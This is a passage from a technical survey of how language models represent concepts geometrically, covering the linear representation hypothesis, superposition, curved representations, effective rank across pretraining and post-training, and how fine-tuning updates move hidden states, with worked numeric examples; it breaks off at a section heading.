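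The gap matters for suppressed concepts because the relevant hidden states are often in the middle layers. Co-occurrence is a reason to expect that a base model has a direction or a curve for a concept, and that much other text helps maintain it. But co-occurrence does not determine which layer the concept appears in, or what happens to it there when later training changes the loss.

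## When a concept is a direction, and how many concepts fit

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that language models represent concepts as directions in the space of hidden states. The term became common after a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues on toy networks. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) counts 11 new papers that used the term in 2023 and 447 in 2025. In the strong version of the hypothesis, every concept that a network uses has its own direction, while the weak version requires this of only some concepts. Counterexamples have refuted the strong version. The weak version is nearly impossible to refute, because its defenders can answer that any concept found to lack a direction was not among those it covers.

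Lee and colleagues conclude that a testable claim has to specify a model, a layer, a concept and a set of texts. The choice of concept alone can decide the result. In a transformer trained on the moves of the board game Othello, linear probes distinguished white pieces from black ones with only 62–75% accuracy, but distinguished the player's own pieces from the opponent's with 99% accuracy.

### Differences, readings and steering

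Researchers call a concept linear in at least three senses, which Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) distinguish in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*. The first is that when word pairs differ only in the concept, the differences between their vectors are parallel. The second is that a linear probe can read the concept from a hidden state. The third is that adding a vector to the hidden state, a form of steering, changes that concept in the output without changing others.

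Suppose a model has four possible next tokens, "king", "queen" and their French translations "roi" and "reine", with the unembedding vectors (0, 0), (1, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 1). Going from male to female adds (1, 0) in both languages, and going from English to French adds (1, 1) for both genders. The differences for each concept are parallel, as the hypothesis requires.

The log-odds of "queen" against "king" and of "reine" against "roi" both equal the inner product of the hidden state with (1, 0), so the difference vector already works as a linear probe for gender. A probe fitted to data may have a different direction because it also picks up correlations in the sample. If most of the French texts were about men, for example, the probe would predict gender partly from language.

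Steering a concept usually takes a different vector from reading it. Adding (1, 0) to the hidden state raises the log-odds of female by 1, but it also raises the log-odds of French by 1, because its inner product with the language vector (1, 1) is 1. Adding (1, −1) also raises the log-odds of female by 1 but leaves the language unchanged. The vector that steers gender alone is therefore 45 degrees away from the vector used to read it. Park and colleagues prove more generally that, in the last layer, a steering vector has a positive inner product with its own concept's difference vector and is perpendicular to the difference vectors of all concepts that can vary independently of it. The steering and difference vectors point the same way if the difference vectors of independent concepts are perpendicular.

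### Why the loss does not fix lengths and angles

Whether two difference vectors are perpendicular depends on coordinates that the training objective leaves open. In the toy model, replace each hidden state (x, y) with (x, x + y) and each unembedding vector (u, v) with (u − v, v). Every score stays the same, because

x(u − v) + (x + y)v = xu + yv

The hidden state (2, 1), for example, becomes (2, 3).

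| Token | Old vector | New vector | Score before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| king | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| queen | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 2 |
| roi | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | 3 |
| reine | (2, 1) | (1, 1) | 5 |

The angle between the gender and language differences grows from 45 to 90 degrees, and the language difference shrinks from length 1.41 to 1. The steering vector for gender changes in the same way as the hidden states, from (1, −1) to (1, 0), and now equals the gender difference.

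The same trick works in any number of dimensions. Multiplying the hidden states by an invertible matrix B and the unembedding vectors by the inverse transpose of B leaves every prediction, and therefore the loss, unchanged. Gradient descent may still tend toward one version, as Jiang and colleagues' theorems about its direction suggest.

After any such change, parallel differences stay parallel and a linear probe can still recover any information it could recover before, but lengths and cosine similarities may differ. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of large language model theory, describes a theorem that, under certain conditions, linear properties hold either in all models that give the same predictions or in none of them.

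### The causal inner product

Park and colleagues propose to measure angles with an inner product that makes independent concepts perpendicular. They call it the causal inner product and estimate it as

⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ v

Here u and v are difference vectors, and Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors of all tokens in the vocabulary. The formula assumes that, for a token drawn at random from the vocabulary, knowing the value of one concept gives no information about an independent one. This assumption still leaves one free number per dimension, and the formula uses the simplest choice for these numbers.

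The assumption holds exactly in the toy vocabulary. The first coordinate has variance 0.5, the second has variance 0.25, and their covariance is 0.25, so the inverse covariance matrix has rows (4, −4) and (−4, 8). Multiplying it by the gender difference (1, 0) gives (4, −4). The ordinary inner product of this vector with the language difference (1, 1) is 0, so the two concepts are perpendicular in the new sense. The vector (4, −4) also points in the same direction as the steering vector (1, −1), so the formula turns an easily measured difference between words into a vector for steering.

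Park and colleagues tested this on the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2 with 27 concepts, such as gender, plural and pairs of languages. Word pairs lined up with the concept's average direction much better than random pairs did for every concept except the relation between a thing and its parts. The French–Spanish direction also separated passages from the French and Spanish Wikipedias, while the gender direction did not. For the prompt "Long live the", the most likely next word was "king". After the researchers added enough of the gender vector, "queen" became the most likely and "king" dropped out of the top five.

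Most of the 27 directions were also nearly perpendicular under the causal inner product, but this is weaker evidence than it appears, because random directions in thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern practically everywhere, even where it should not occur. The steering results are stronger evidence, since we would not expect a random direction to put "queen" first.

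Word pairs also limit which concepts the method can handle. Nguyen and Leng (2025) observe in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* that no single token makes the sentence "The earth is flat" untruthful. Word pairs can also be ambiguous, since "king" and "queen" are also neighbouring playing cards. Nguyen and Leng instead combine the differences between hidden states for contrasting prompts. Park, Choe and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, extend the definition to concepts without a natural opposite, such as being an animal. The theorems still cover only the last layer, but probes and steering tend to work best in the middle layers. Lee and colleagues list the reason as an open problem.

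### A family of claims

In September 2026, Yao, Li and Liu argued in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that the hypothesis is a family of claims that remain true under different changes of coordinates. If someone multiplies the hidden states by an invertible matrix B, they must also multiply a steering vector by B, but they must multiply a probe's weights by the inverse transpose of B. Steering vectors and probe weights have the same number of entries, so researchers often compare them by cosine similarity, or add a probe's weights to hidden states as if they were a steering vector. Both steps assume a particular inner product, which researchers usually don't state.

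The location in the network also matters. An attention head computes its weights from the inner products of query and key vectors. Multiplying the queries by an invertible matrix and the keys by its inverse transpose leaves those weights unchanged, at least in the standard design. KeyDiff, a method for saving memory, discards stored keys based on their cosine similarity, which this change can alter. It could therefore discard different tokens from two copies of a model with identical outputs.

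Yao and colleagues accept the objection that training produces one particular set of weights, and that the angles in it are facts about the model people actually use. But they reply that researchers must find the same angles in other training runs before drawing a more general conclusion. Comparisons between a base model and its fine-tuned version are more reliable than comparisons between separately trained models, because fine-tuning starts from the base model's coordinates.

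### Superposition and interference

Superposition is a way for a model to represent more concepts than it has dimensions, by giving them directions that are only nearly perpendicular. The hidden state is then a sum,

h = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + z₃a₃ + …

where a₁ is the direction of the first concept and z₁ is its strength in the text. For most concepts the strength is zero, because any one text involves few of them.

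The inner product of h with a₁ is z₁ plus interference from the other active concepts. Each contributes its strength times the cosine between its direction and a₁. Suppose 40 other concepts are active with strength 1, along random directions in 4,096 dimensions. Each contributes about 1/64, or 0.016, with a random sign. Because the signs are random, their variances add, and the total interference has a standard deviation of √40/64, or about 0.1. The inner product is therefore about 1 ± 0.1 if the first concept is present with strength 1, and about 0 ± 0.1 if it is absent.

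A concept counts as present when its reading exceeds 0.5. With 40 concepts active, this threshold gives a false alarm about once in five million readings, which is about one in every five hidden states if the model stores a million concepts. With 400 active, the noise rises to 0.31, and about 55,000 of the million concepts give false alarms in each hidden state. The number of false alarms therefore depends far more on how many concepts are active at once than on how many are stored.

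Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?*, set a stricter standard, in which the reading error must stay below a tolerance ε for every possible combination of active concepts. In the worst case, the interference from the k other active concepts all has the same sign, so keeping every cosine between directions below ε/k is enough. They prove that *d* dimensions have room for at least exp(*d*ε²/4k²) such directions. For 4,096 dimensions and a tolerance of 0.5, this bound is about 8.9 million concepts if four others are active, 28,000 if five are, and 55 if eight are, which is fewer than the 4,096 that perpendicular directions would allow.

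The number of dimensions needed for this guarantee grows roughly with the square of the number of active concepts, but only with the logarithm of the number stored. Garg and colleagues also prove that no other arrangement of directions does much better. For typical rather than worst-case interference, the calculation with 40 concepts implies that the number of dimensions needs to grow only in proportion to the number of active concepts. We can't determine from either result how many concepts a real model stores, because nobody knows how many are active in a typical hidden state.

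Non-linear decoders need fewer dimensions than linear ones. Results on compressed sensing, the recovery of sparse signals from few measurements, show that k log(m/k) dimensions are enough, up to a constant factor, for m concepts of which at most k are active at once, even in the worst case. A hidden state can therefore be an exact sum of concept directions, and determine the strength of every concept exactly, even when no set of linear probes can read all the concepts accurately. Adding a threshold to the probes does not help much.

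The vector that writes a concept into the sum can also differ from the vector that reads it. Garg and colleagues construct an example by adding one large shared component to all the writing vectors and another, nearly perpendicular to the first, to all the reading vectors. If each shared component is three times as long as the part specific to the concept, the writing vectors of different concepts have cosines of about 0.9, while the writing and reading vectors of the same concept have a cosine of about 0.1. Every reading is still accurate if there are enough dimensions. Such arrangements are impossible if all the vectors must have a length close to 1.

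### Evidence for a fixed set of directions

If hidden states are sums of this kind, the set of directions may be unique. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) proves that any smaller set of directions that describes the same states exactly must, for some states, use at least twice as many active concepts. The proof assumes that every combination of concepts, up to the maximum number active at once, occurs in some text, which is a demanding condition for real language.

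To test the theory, they trained sparse autoencoders, which learn such sums from data, on two models that turn texts into vectors. About 70% of the directions in dictionaries of roughly 4,000 directions had a match in every larger dictionary, up to one with 131,072. Between dictionaries trained on different kinds of text, 26–59% of the directions matched, compared with at most 15% for principal components. These results support the idea of a common core of directions, but many directions depended on the size of the dictionary or the choice of texts.

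A fixed dictionary is also of limited use if its directions change meaning within a conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, fitted a direction that separated true from false answers to yes-or-no questions in Gemma 3 27B. After an "opposite day" prompt with a few examples, the true and false answers switched sides. The direction may have tracked the answer the model was expected to give, which is usually the true one.

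The researchers then fitted a new direction that tracked truth in both ordinary and opposite-day prompts. They replayed conversations in which a chatbot discussed its own consciousness or described the spiritual power of chakras. Questions about basic science stayed on the correct side of the direction, but questions about the conversation's topic switched sides. A story clearly framed as science fiction had a much weaker effect. Steering along such a direction could also have very different effects at different points in a conversation. A probe fitted on short prompts may therefore give misleading readings later in a conversation, even if the concept is still linearly readable at every point.

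### Concepts that need more than one dimension

The days of the week lie on a circle, for the same statistical reasons as the months. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) gives a test for whether such a shape is a combination of simpler concepts. A shape is reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into parts that are either statistically independent or never active together. Latitude and longitude can be split in the first way, and dog breeds in the second. The circle of days can't be split in either way. If Monday is at angle zero, Tuesday and Sunday have the same first coordinate and differ only in the second.

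Engels and colleagues also tested whether models use the circles. They gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral correctly answered 31 of 49 questions about days and 125 of 144 about months, and Llama answered 29 about days and 143 about months. The researchers then moved the hidden state for the named day to another day's position on the circle and set the rest of the hidden state to its average over all prompts. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole hidden state. GPT-2 has the circles too, but it got only 8 day questions and 10 month questions right, so having a circle is not enough for calendar arithmetic.

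These results refute the claim that every concept is a single direction, but not a broader version of the hypothesis. Engels and colleagues accept that a circle is linear in the sense that it lies in a plane. They suggest that a hidden state is a sum of points from many nearly perpendicular low-dimensional spaces, some of them lines and some planes. Their search found few other shapes that they could interpret, and they do not know whether such shapes are rare or their method missed them.

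### Straight readings of curved shapes

Other representations curve through more dimensions. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of numbers drawn from a normal distribution, and the model learned to predict further numbers with about the right mean and spread. As the mean went from 300 to 700, the hidden states traced out a curve. Steering halfway along the straight line between the curve's ends gave predictions centred on 500 but spread far too widely. Steering along the curve kept the spread much closer to the correct value.

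Linear probes could still distinguish nine means, with an accuracy of 0.87 at the first layer and 0.99 at the last. They needed a separate direction for each mean, because a probe trained to separate 300 from 350 worked less well the further along the curve it was applied. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (2026) likewise reports accuracies above 94% for indentation and table columns in all three models it examined, and finds that the column positions lie along a curve.

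As with the years of history, a concept can be read accurately by a linear function even when the hidden states lie on a curve. Predicting the hidden states from the concept can reveal that curve. Suppose a concept has the values −1, 0 and 1 in three texts, and their hidden states are (−1, 3), (0, 0) and (1, 3). The points form a V, yet the first coordinate gives the concept's value exactly. A linear prediction of the hidden state from the concept, however, accounts for only 25% of the hidden state's variance, because the second coordinate is uncorrelated with the concept and has a variance of 2, compared with 0.67 for the first.

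Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, use this reverse prediction as a test. They passed two numbers through a fixed set of random waves and then through a network with random weights. Once the network was about 100 units wide, a linear probe could recover both numbers almost perfectly. But at a width of 1,024, a linear function of the two numbers accounted for only about 20% of the variance in the network's output vectors. Training the network to output the numbers raised this share to 78%, and adding a strong penalty on large weights raised it to 99%, although the probe recovered the numbers equally well from both trained networks. Six pretrained vision models fell between the random network and the one trained with the penalty. The study did not test language models.

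The bend can make a concept harder to remove. If we delete the first coordinate from the three points above, no linear predictor can beat a constant guess on squared error, but the second coordinate still separates the text with the value 0 from the other two.

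## How many dimensions a model uses, from pretraining to post-training

A small number of directions account for most of the variation in a model's hidden states, even when each state is a vector of 4,096 numbers. During pretraining, the number of these directions falls, rises, then falls again, while the loss decreases steadily. Post-training changes it further, and some evidence suggests that certain stages raise it while others lower it.

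### Spectrum, effective rank and decay rate

To measure how hidden states spread across dimensions, researchers run a model on many texts, collect the states and compute the variance along each principal component. These variances are the eigenvalues of the states' covariance matrix, and the covariance spectrum lists them from largest to smallest.

Effective rank condenses the spectrum into one number. If pᵢ is component i's share of the total variance, then

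effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

The sum, with its minus sign, is the entropy of the shares. Four equal shares of 0.25 have entropy ln 4, so the effective rank is 4. Shares of 97, 1, 1 and 1 per cent have entropy 0.168 and an effective rank of about 1.2, although the points still vary in four directions. The four points from the earlier examples, (5, 5), (1, 1), (4, 2) and (2, 4), have variances of 4 and 1, which gives an effective rank of 1.65.

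The second common measure is the rate α at which the eigenvalues decay. In language models they roughly follow a power law, with the i-th proportional to i^(−α). If α is 1, the tenth component has a tenth of the first one's variance, and if α is 2, it has a hundredth. In 4,096 dimensions, the effective rank is about 430 when α is 1 and about 5 when α is 2. In 2,048 dimensions, it is only about 280 when α is 1. Because effective rank changes with width even when the decay rate doesn't, the decay rate is better for comparing models of different widths.

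A few extreme hidden states can badly distort either measure. Suppose the states have variance 1 in each of 100 directions, except that one token in 512 has a value of 1,000 along one of them. The effective rank then drops from 100 to about 1.5. The first token of a text often has such an extreme hidden state, so *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold* (Roger, Legate and colleagues, 2026) leaves it out. Some papers also compute the shares from eigenvalues and others from singular values, which are proportional to the square roots of the eigenvalues. For the four points, using singular values would raise the effective rank from 1.65 to 1.89.

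Effective rank, like angles, depends on coordinates that the loss does not determine, so it does not measure information. If we double the second component of the four points and halve that of the unembedding vectors, the predictions stay the same, but both variances are then 4 and the effective rank rises to 2. Here too, comparisons within one training run are safer than comparisons between runs.

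A set of vectors is anisotropic if it spreads unevenly over the available directions. One measure of this is the average cosine between pairs of vectors. *Can AI Mature a Model's Geometry?* (Golnari and Sanei, 2026) describes it as showing how narrow a cone the vectors fill. Average cosine and effective rank can lead to different conclusions. The four points have an average cosine of 0.93, which indicates a very narrow cone, but this falls to −0.33 once we subtract their mean. Their effective rank is 1.65 out of a possible 2 both before and after the subtraction.

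Researchers have not agreed on an explanation for anisotropy. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues, 2026) lists several possible causes. Frequent tokens may dominate the updates and push many vectors in the same direction. Attention may itself make token vectors more alike. The cause may also be Adam, the usual training algorithm, which scales each weight's steps according to the size of its past gradients.

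### Three phases of pretraining

In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) computed both measures on checkpoints saved at many points in pretraining. They used OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters and Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion. For each checkpoint, they ran 15,000 sequences of web text through the model and took the last layer's hidden state at the last token of each sequence.

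The effective rank first collapsed while the learning rate was still ramping up, and OLMo-2 7B produced repetitive text that had little to do with the prompt. The effective rank then grew two- to threefold, in what Li and colleagues call the "entropy-seeking" phase. In the third, "compression-seeking" phase, it fell again because variance remained along the leading components and shrank along others. Intermediate layers went through the same three phases. OLMo-2 7B showed signs of further expansion and compression late in its training, so a long run may have more than three phases.

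To see what the models were learning in each phase, Li and colleagues compared Pythia's output with that of an ∞-gram model, which finds the longest run of tokens immediately before the current position that also occurs in the training text, and predicts the next token by counting what followed that run. On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, the run was four tokens or shorter in 72% of cases, so the rank correlation between the two models' probabilities for the answers shows how closely Pythia follows the statistics of short token sequences. This correlation rose during the expansion, peaked towards the end of it, and then levelled off or fell slightly.

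Question-answering accuracy followed a different pattern. On SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, it improved in both phases. On TriviaQA, it rose suddenly at about the time the correlation levelled off, so most of the gain came during compression. Li and colleagues infer that models learn short-range statistics during expansion and longer-range dependencies during compression.

The timing fits this account but doesn't establish it. For Pythia models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, the correlation between SciQ accuracy and effective rank across each model's checkpoints was between −0.64 and −0.89. But accuracy improves with further training, so anything that declines over the same period will correlate negatively with it. Accuracy also rose during the expansion, when effective rank was growing. Li and colleagues call their findings "primarily correlational".

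*Learning is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026) used a different measure and found expansion followed by compression in only some models. The study rescaled hidden states to length 1, compared each with 100 random directions, and estimated how much information the result carries about the input tokens. In OLMo-2 7B and 32B, the representations expanded until the loss levelled off, then slowly compressed. Those of OLMo-2 1B also expanded, but then oscillated without compressing much. Those of Pythia 6.9B were still expanding late in training, which Conklin and colleagues attribute to too little training data. Li and colleagues had found compression in both OLMo-2 1B and Pythia 6.9B. The two measures need not agree, since Conklin and colleagues discard the lengths of the vectors and average over all layers, but the pattern evidently does not hold for every model under every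 measure.

### A toy model of expansion and compression

Li and colleagues reproduced the phases in a model simple enough to analyse. A linear map turns each example into a feature vector, and a weight matrix W turns that vector into one score per class. The classes stand for tokens, the feature vectors stand for hidden states, and W stands for the unembedding. Gradient descent trains both the linear map and W on the pretraining loss.

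Let F be the matrix with one feature vector per row, and A the matrix of errors, which holds the predicted class probabilities with 1 subtracted from the correct class's entry. With learning rate η, a small training step changes F by −ηAWᵀ and the weights W by −ηFᵀA, so FᵀF and WWᵀ change by the same amount. If they start equal, they stay equal, and the features and the weights then extend along the same directions by the same amounts.

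The extent along each direction then grows in proportion to its current size. If the errors push equally hard along two directions of size 2 and 1, the first grows twice as fast, so their ratio and the effective rank stay constant. The rank changes only when the errors push harder along one direction than along another.

In the simulation, the model separates the frequent classes first, because they contribute most of the error. As it grows more confident about those classes, the space expands and the effective rank rises. The model separates the rare classes last. Because it has fewer dimensions than classes, no unused direction is left for them by then, so their differences go mostly into the direction that is already dominant, and the effective rank falls.

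The control runs tested the two conditions in this account. When every class was equally frequent, the effective rank kept rising after the initial collapse. The same happened when the model had three dimensions for four classes, enough to place four points at equal distances from one another. Replacing the loss with squared error also removed the compression, and the model then learned only the most frequent classes when frequencies were unequal.

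In the toy model, then, compression requires skewed frequencies and fewer dimensions than classes, as well as the usual loss. Real language models meet all these conditions. But the derivation assumes that features are linear and that learning from one example doesn't change the model's output on the others, and the second assumption is false for transformers. Li and colleagues did not remove either the skewed frequencies or the shortage of dimensions from a real pretraining run, so the toy model shows a possible mechanism but doesn't prove that it operates in large models.

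### Effective rank as a predictor of performance

Kulkarni and colleagues tested whether a model's spectrum can be used to judge its quality. They used 108 small models, with 4 to 75 million parameters outside the embeddings, that differed in batch size, weight decay (a penalty that keeps weights small), learning rate and amount of training text. They looked mainly at the effective rank of the unembedding matrix. Better models tended to have a higher rank, but there were many exceptions.

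The training settings explained much of the pattern. Larger batches consistently raised the effective rank, but the loss was lowest at an intermediate batch size. Weaker weight decay lowered the rank, and the smallest models performed best with weaker decay. Earlier work had attributed the worsening of small Pythia models late in pretraining to low rank. Pythia-14M did get worse just as its rank dropped sharply, but an OLMo-style model of the same size showed neither effect. Another, trained with small batches on less text, reached a much lower rank without getting worse.

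Kulkarni and colleagues also measured the effective rank of the last layer's hidden states. It varied little between training settings and did not account for the differences in performance, which is evidence against using effective rank to choose between models. The result does not contradict the phases found by Li and colleagues, which describe change within a single run, in far larger models.

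Some small networks memorise their training examples long before they suddenly begin to generalise, an effect known as grokking. The entropy of the spectrum can fall during this change, but *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) reports that in simple feed-forward networks the entropy collapsed without grokking. Compression alone is therefore not enough to produce generalisation, even in small networks.

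### What the leading components leave out

Li and colleagues also tested whether the components with the most variance carry the information a model needs. They either deleted the top 10 or 50 components from the hidden states or kept only those, then measured accuracy on SciQ, where each question has four options and guessing would score about 0.25.

| Model | Unchanged | Only top 10 kept | Only top 50 kept | Top 10 removed | Top 50 removed |
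|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 0.838 | 0.225 | 0.318 | 0.849 | 0.835 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.896 | 0.202 | 0.327 | 0.893 | 0.906 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.970 | 0.155 | 0.308 | 0.966 | 0.970 |

Keeping only the ten leading directions left Pythia-1B no better than guessing on SciQ, while removing them made almost no difference. Even 50 directions were far too few. Li and colleagues conclude that the model needs the full spectrum. However, they did not test how many of the smallest components a model could lose, so the experiment supports a slightly weaker claim, that the information SciQ requires lies largely outside the top 50 directions or is duplicated outside them.

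Variance is a poor guide to importance because it depends on how common a concept is. Suppose a formatting feature has strength 3 in half of all texts, and a medical concept has strength 1 in one text in a hundred. Their variances are 2.25 and 0.0099, a ratio of more than 200. A plot of the leading components would show the formatting feature and miss the medical concept, even if the model uses the medical concept correctly whenever it appears.

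This doesn't undermine the finding that the months form a circle. The researchers chose twelve inputs that differed in little except the month, so the month dominated the variance. On a broad mixture of texts, the leading components show what varies most across that mixture. A concept's absence from them is not evidence that the model lacks it, and deleting those components is a poor way to make a model forget.

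### Dimension across layers

The spread also varies with depth. In *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026) ran about 16 million tokens through eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo-2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The effective rank of the hidden states rose over roughly the first fifth of the layers and then, in all but one model, stayed stable through the middle layers. In about the last fifth, the vectors each layer adds grew up to ten times longer and, in seven of the eight models, spread across fewer directions. Lombardo and colleagues interpret this as the model selecting one next token and encoding it in a form the unembedding can decode.

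*A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) found a similar plateau in OLMo-2 and Mistral 7B, followed by a collapse in about the last 20% of the layers. On the paper's normalised scale, the effective rank of OLMo-2 13B fell from about 0.05 to below 0.01. The model may lose some detail in this collapse. *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) reports that, for most combinations of model and dataset, a layer's effective rank correlates with how well it preserves the relations between colours (correlations of 0.76 to 0.99).

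Intrinsic dimension, another measure, behaves differently. It is the number of coordinates needed to specify a point's position within the cloud, even if the cloud is curved. The calendar curve has an intrinsic dimension of 1, because the time of year alone specifies a point on it, but the predicted vectors of the twelve months have an effective rank of about 6.7. In the studies that Golnari and Sanei summarise, intrinsic dimension rises and then falls with depth.

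Researchers can also measure the spread among the tokens of a single prompt, which is lowest near the middle of the network. Skean and colleagues argued that these compressed middle layers hold the best representations. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) disputes this. It reports that the quality of the representations dips at 40–60% of the network's depth, where the spread reaches its minimum and begins to recover.

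### Opposite changes in post-training

Li and colleagues tracked the same last-layer measure through the post-training of Tülu 3.1, an assistant built from the base model Llama 3.1 8B in three stages. The effective rank rose steadily during SFT and again during DPO, then fell steadily during RLVR. They suggest that it rose during DPO probably because the DPO loss has the same form as the contrastive losses used to train image models. Those losses train a network to tell good examples from bad ones, and they also tend to increase the number of dimensions in use.

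They link the rise under SFT to a closer fit to the training examples. To test this, they fine-tuned OLMo-2 1B from different pretraining checkpoints on conversations from Anthropic. Starting from a later checkpoint gave a lower loss on new conversations of the same kind, but the loss on a different dataset, AlpacaFarm, levelled off or grew slightly. The win rate of these models against versions fine-tuned on AlpacaFarm also fell, from 14% to 9%, as the starting checkpoint got later. The later checkpoints had both a higher effective rank and more pretraining, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

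To test RLVR, Li and colleagues used problems from the AMC 23 mathematics competition and counted a problem as solved if at least one attempt was correct. With 16 attempts per problem, the model after 2,400 steps of RLVR solved more problems than the DPO model it started from. With 256 attempts, it solved fewer than either the DPO model or earlier RLVR checkpoints.

A made-up example with two problems shows how that can happen. Suppose the original model solves one problem in 5% of attempts and the other in 1%, and RLVR raises the first figure to 60% but lowers the second to zero. With 16 attempts at each problem, the original model solves 35% of the problems on average and the new one 50%. With 256 attempts, the original solves 96%, while the new one stays at 50% because it never solves the second problem. Li and colleagues suggest that a higher effective rank helps a model search, but they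 did not test this by changing the rank directly.

Studies from 2026 give only limited support for the rise under SFT. Zhao and colleagues found nearly the same curve of effective rank across layers in base models and their SFT versions, although the hidden states differed, chiefly in the last layers. In *LoRi* (2026), fine-tuning a small Llama model on worked solutions to coding problems reduced the number of dimensions that hold 95% of the spectrum's energy from 293 to 85, while accuracy improved on three coding benchmarks. That analysis covered all layers and all tokens of the reasoning, not just the last token, so the last-layer measure could still have risen. Roger and colleagues also describe selective compression in a small Qwen3 model that they trained to forecast time series. The safest conclusion is that the rise occurred in Tülu's SFT stage and that SFT on other data can have the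 opposite effect.

For SFT, the evidence suggests that a higher effective rank goes with less varied answers. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) sampled 16 answers per prompt from versions of Olmo 3 on 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The reasoning model lost 62% of the base model's diversity at SFT and another 4% at DPO, then regained 4% under reinforcement learning. The ordinary assistant lost 38%, 23% and 5% at the same three stages. Models trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model kept 93%.

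Effective rank, as Li and colleagues compute it, measures roughly how many dimensions a model uses to represent many different texts, while output diversity measures how much its answers to one prompt vary. A model could represent 10,000 prompts in hundreds of dimensions and still give the same answer each time it is given a particular prompt.

The training data also affect diversity. *What pass@k Cannot Measure* (2026) compares reinforcement learning with rejection fine-tuning, which imitates the model's own successful answers. In all three repetitions of an experiment on school mathematics problems, reinforcement learning reduced the variety of answers and rejection fine-tuning increased it. This matches the contrast between RLVR and SFT in Tülu but conflicts with the large losses of diversity after SFT in Olmo 3. Karouzos and colleagues attribute those losses to the data, because the reasoning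 model learned from the answers of only two teacher models.

Hidden states can move without their effective rank changing. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) finds that SFT moves hidden states to a different region of the space, and that later reinforcement learning largely leaves them there. If SFT moved every state by the same vector, their covariance would stay the same, and so would their effective rank.

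The spectrum of the hidden states can also change when the spectrum of the weights does not. According to *GRRR* (2026), both SFT and reinforcement learning leave the singular values of the weight matrices almost unchanged. Suppose a layer's inputs have variances of 4 and 1, and its matrix stretches the first coordinate by 3 and leaves the second unchanged. The outputs have variances of 36 and 1, and an effective rank of 1.13. If fine-tuning makes the matrix stretch the second coordinate by 3 instead of the first, its singular values are still 3 and 1, but the outputs now have variances of 4 and 9, and an effective rank of 1.85.

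## How a change in the weights moves the hidden states

Fine-tuning acts on the weights, and the hidden states change as a result. Suppose a layer multiplies its input x by a matrix W, and fine-tuning replaces W with W + ΔW. The output is then

(W + ΔW)x = Wx + ΔWx

so it has shifted by ΔWx. The shift depends on the input, so the same update can move the hidden states of some texts a long way and leave others almost where they were.

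The output of the first matrix that fine-tuning changes shifts only by ΔWx, because its input x is the same in both models. A later matrix receives an input that has already shifted by some vector δ, so its output shifts by ΔWx + Wδ + ΔWδ. The first term comes from the layer's own update. The second comes from applying the old weights to the earlier shift, so a layer with unchanged weights can still give a different output. The third is small if both changes are small. The residual stream also carries δ forward directly, since each layer only adds to it.

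### Low-rank updates

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a cheap and common way to fine-tune. Developers freeze W and train two narrow matrices whose product is ΔW. An update of rank r has the form

ΔW = b₁a₁ᵀ + b₂a₂ᵀ + … + bᵣaᵣᵀ

where each a is as long as the input and each b as long as the output. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has about 16.8 million weights, while a LoRA update of rank 8 for that matrix has only 65,536 trainable numbers.

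When ΔW has rank one, the shift is the vector b multiplied by the number a·x. Let b = (0, 2) and a = (1, 0), so that ΔW has the rows (0, 0) and (2, 0). For the input x = (0.5, 3), a·x is 0.5, and the state moves by 0.5 × (0, 2) = (0, 1). The input (−1, 7) gives a shift of (0, −2). Every shift lies along b, and the input determines only its length and sign. When ΔW has rank r, every shift lies in the space spanned by b₁ to bᵣ.

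The shift is nearly constant if a·x varies little across inputs. The inputs (0.4, −1), (0.5, 3) and (0.6, 2) have very different second coordinates, but their shifts are (0, 0.8), (0, 1) and (0, 1.2), with an average of (0, 1). If the first coordinates had been −0.5, 0 and 0.5, the average shift would have been zero, and anyone who looked only at the average would have seen no change.

The average shift equals the weight update ΔW times the average input, whatever the rank of ΔW. Hidden states in real models share a large offset, so the average input is far from zero, and an update can easily move the hidden states of all texts in the same direction.

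### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

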